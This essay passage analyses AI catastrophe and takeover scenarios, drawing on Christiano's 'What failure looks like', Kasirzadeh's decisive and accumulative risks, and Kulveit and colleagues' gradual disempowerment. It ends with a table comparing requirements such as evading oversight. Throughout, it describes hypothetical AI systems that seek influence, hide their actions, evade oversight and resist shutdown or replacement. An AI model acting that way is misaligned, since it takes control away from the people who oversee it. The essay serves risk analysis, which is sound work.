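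Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. People already do all of these things, so a takeover by ordinary means would require an unusual combination of human skills, plus enough machines to use them everywhere at once.

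### Why a few dangerous skills might be enough

An AI that lacks most human skills could also cause a catastrophe, because people might supply the missing skills. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into malicious use, races between AI developers, accidents caused by badly run organisations, and rogue AI. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, summarises malicious use as people deliberately using powerful AI to cause widespread harm, for example by engineering pandemics or spreading propaganda.

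The risk of biological weapons supports the claim that AI needs only a few dangerous capabilities to contribute to a catastrophe. A system that knew a great deal about viruses but could not plan a week ahead might still help a terrorist who could. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott worries about the return of smallpox for this reason. Expert knowledge used to be one of the main barriers to biological weapons, and AI could give it to people who lack it. This requires no superhuman ability, because the knowledge came from human experts.

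Whether a few skills are enough depends on the outcome. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as catastrophic but not necessarily existential. A terrorist with an AI adviser might kill that many people. Permanent control of the world would take much more, because someone would have to keep governing, defending and supplying the new regime. If human conspirators did this work with AI's help, the result could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not be an AI takeover, because the conspirators would be in control, at least at first.

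A narrow system that tried to take over without human partners might be excellent at hacking but lack other skills it needed, such as repairing an electrical transformer or negotiating with a general. Bostrom would say that it could use one skill to acquire the others, but that depends on how well AI can improve itself. So the claim that a few dangerous capabilities are enough for catastrophe is strong for catastrophes that begin with human misuse, but much weaker for a takeover by AI alone.

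### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control without a superintelligence suddenly appearing. The first part of the essay describes a slow decline that ends with "a whimper", and the second describes a collapse that ends with "a bang".

The decline happens because some goals are easier to measure than others. A government can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are, and a company can measure profit more easily than the good it does its customers. AI makes people better at achieving whatever they can measure. A government can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, but also by discouraging victims from going to the police.

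Testing many ideas makes this worse, even if none of them is very clever. Suppose one policy in 10,000 hides crime, and so lowers the crime figures more than any honest policy does. A police force that tries 20 policies has a 0.2% chance of finding one like this. An AI that tests 50,000 in simulation has a more than 99% chance, and it will recommend that policy because it has the best score.

At first, people can notice that something is wrong and choose a better measure. Christiano expects this to become harder as the systems grow more complicated and people get more of their information from AI. In his scenario, investors still legally own very profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they are changing the world. Nobody attacks them, and things are going well by every measure they can see.

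Christiano's "going out with a bang" scenario involves systems that have learned to seek influence. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence might perform well in order to get it. Such systems could spread through the economy while doing their jobs properly. Christiano thinks people would probably lose control during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, and the disruption would put others in situations they weren't trained for, causing them to fail too. People could then neither run the country without the systems nor regain control of them.

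Failures spread like this in other complicated systems. In Chin's example, a minor disruption to a highly efficient global supply chain could set off feedback loops and a collapse out of proportion to its cause. But supply chains usually recover, because people reroute ships and find new suppliers. Christiano's scenario requires a society in which people have forgotten how to do such work, or in which the failing systems resist replacement. The first part of his account does not need this resistance, so it requires less of the AI, but it also gives people much longer to notice.

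### Decisive and accumulative risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A *decisive* risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and economic instability. Each harm might be tolerable alone, but together they weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

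Accumulated harms can make a society much more likely to collapse. For example, a healthy society that can survive everything except a once-in-200-years shock has about a 22% chance of meeting one over 50 years. If those harms weaken it so much that a once-in-20-years shock is enough, the chance rises to about 92%. The fatal shock might be a drought or a bank failure unrelated to AI, so historians might never agree on how far AI was to blame.

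Gradual loss of control doesn't require a capable AI, and it may already be happening in part. In RAND's discussion, Benjamin Boudreaux says AI could, like climate change, be a slow-moving catastrophe, one that weakens institutions and people's power over their own lives. He says this requires neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence. He points to the effects on trust and mental health of social media, which he regards as a form of AI.

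It is difficult to show that these harms would lead to a permanent loss, because societies usually recover from one shock, such as a bank failure, before the next. Sienicki and Sienicki treat irreversible collapse as a separate outcome, in which people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. To show that AI could cause such a collapse, Kasirzadeh would have to explain why harms would accumulate faster than people repair them and why the survivors could not rebuild. Evidence that social media has reduced trust supports only an early step in that argument.

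### How people could lose influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain more fully why people might not be able to reverse the decline. They start with two reasons why institutions serve people at all. One is that people control them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going to court. The other is that institutions depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers, so neither can ignore them completely.

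AI could weaken this dependence. If machines do most of the work, a government can collect most of its taxes from the companies that own them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies could sell more to each other and less to ordinary people, who would have little income to spend. AI might also write most of the news, entertainment and political argument that shapes what people want.

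When people do all the work, a general strike stops the country. If AI does 95% of it, the same strike might reduce output by about 5%, and the government could wait for it to end, unless the strikers have jobs that nobody else can do. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders has mattered even more, and an army of machines trained to obey would not refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

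These losses would reinforce each other. People with less income have less political influence, so governments pass fewer laws that protect their income. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to faster and cheaper rivals, and a country that did so might fear its neighbours. People would lose control without anyone deciding that they should, because each manager who replaced a department with AI would be making a reasonable choice.

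This argument also does not require the individual systems to be misaligned, as both versions of the case for catastrophe otherwise do. Even if every system did what its owner asked, people could still lose their influence through the combined effect of the owners' choices. Misaligned systems would make matters worse, but progress in giving AI the right aims would not by itself solve the problem.

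Gradual loss of control does not require superhuman abilities, since AI systems only have to do ordinary work more cheaply than people. But it does require a great many of them, because a few thousand copies could not replace a country's labour force, however good they were.

### Whether institutions would adapt

The most serious objection is that people would keep legal control throughout. AI systems can't vote or own shares, so people would own the companies, and voters could tax those companies and share out the proceeds. Retired people in rich countries already live without working, and politicians pay close attention to them. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, partly because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Societies have also adapted to disruptive technology. Industrialisation brought child labour and terrible working conditions, and people responded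 with trade unions, safety laws and public pensions.

Jonathan Welburn makes a version of this objection in RAND's discussion. His worst case is a society in which the owners of capital have all the wealth and make all the decisions. He expects this to be temporary because it is up to people to create policies that prevent it, though such a society might harm people for generations.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests a reply. Factory workers won better laws at a time when their employers needed them and they could strike. Governments that extended the vote had often just asked the new voters to fight in wars. If AI removes the need for workers and soldiers, people will have to adapt without the leverage they had last time. Norway's example is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of its economy and all of its army still depend on Norwegians.

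Societies also take time to adapt. Britain passed its first effective factory law in 1833 and did not give all adult men the vote until 1918. If AI replaced most human labour within 20 years, a political response at that pace would come far too late. Governments can respond quickly, as many did during the Second World War, but they were then facing an enemy that everyone could see.

Legal ownership may not give people control either. An owner who dismisses her AI managers has to replace them, and if she can't judge their work, she will need another AI to advise her.

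The objection does show that the process is not automatic, since people could pass laws while their votes and labour still count. It also distinguishes most people losing power from humanity losing control. If a few thousand owners understood their systems well enough to command them, nearly everyone else would be powerless, but some humans would still shape the future. Welburn's worst case is of this kind, and it could be as hard to escape as a loss of control by all humans.

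The claim that the loss of control would be permanent has the least evidence, because no modern society has yet handed over enough work to AI to test it. Oil states show that governments can neglect people they don't need, but some of these governments have fallen to revolutions. Those revolutions succeeded when soldiers changed sides, so they offer little reassurance.

### The requirements compared

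In the table below, a feature is required if the outcome would be very unlikely without it, and helpful if it makes the outcome easier or more likely. The named works don't use these categories, so the entries are inferences from the mechanisms those works describe.

| Outcome | Abilities beyond human reach | Large numbers | Speed | Inscrutable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by direct attack | Helpful, mainly for persuasion and concealment (Scientific American) | Helpful, for acting against survivors without human labour (Scientific American) | Helpful, because people have less time to detect the attack (Mediafax) | Required, because the AI must hide its actions (Scientific American) |
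| Extinction after a takeover | Unnecessary, because any means will do (*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*) | Helpful, for keeping control (Karnofsky) | Unnecessary, because there is no deadline (*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*) | Unnecessary, because people can no longer intervene (*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*) |
| Takeover with a new weapon | Probably required, to invent it without long experiments (Yudkowsky) | Unnecessary, if one system can build the weapon (Yudkowsky) | Helpful, because rivals have less time to catch up (Bostrom) | Required, because people must not foresee the attack (Yudkowsky) |
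| Takeover with ordinary weapons | Unnecessary (Karnofsky) | Required (Karnofsky) | Helpful (Amodei) | Required, because the AI must evade oversight (Axios) |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unnecessary (RAND) | Required, to replace most human labour (Kulveit and colleagues) | Helpful, because institutions have less time to adapt (Kulveit and colleagues) | Helpful, because owners can't judge what they own (Christiano) |
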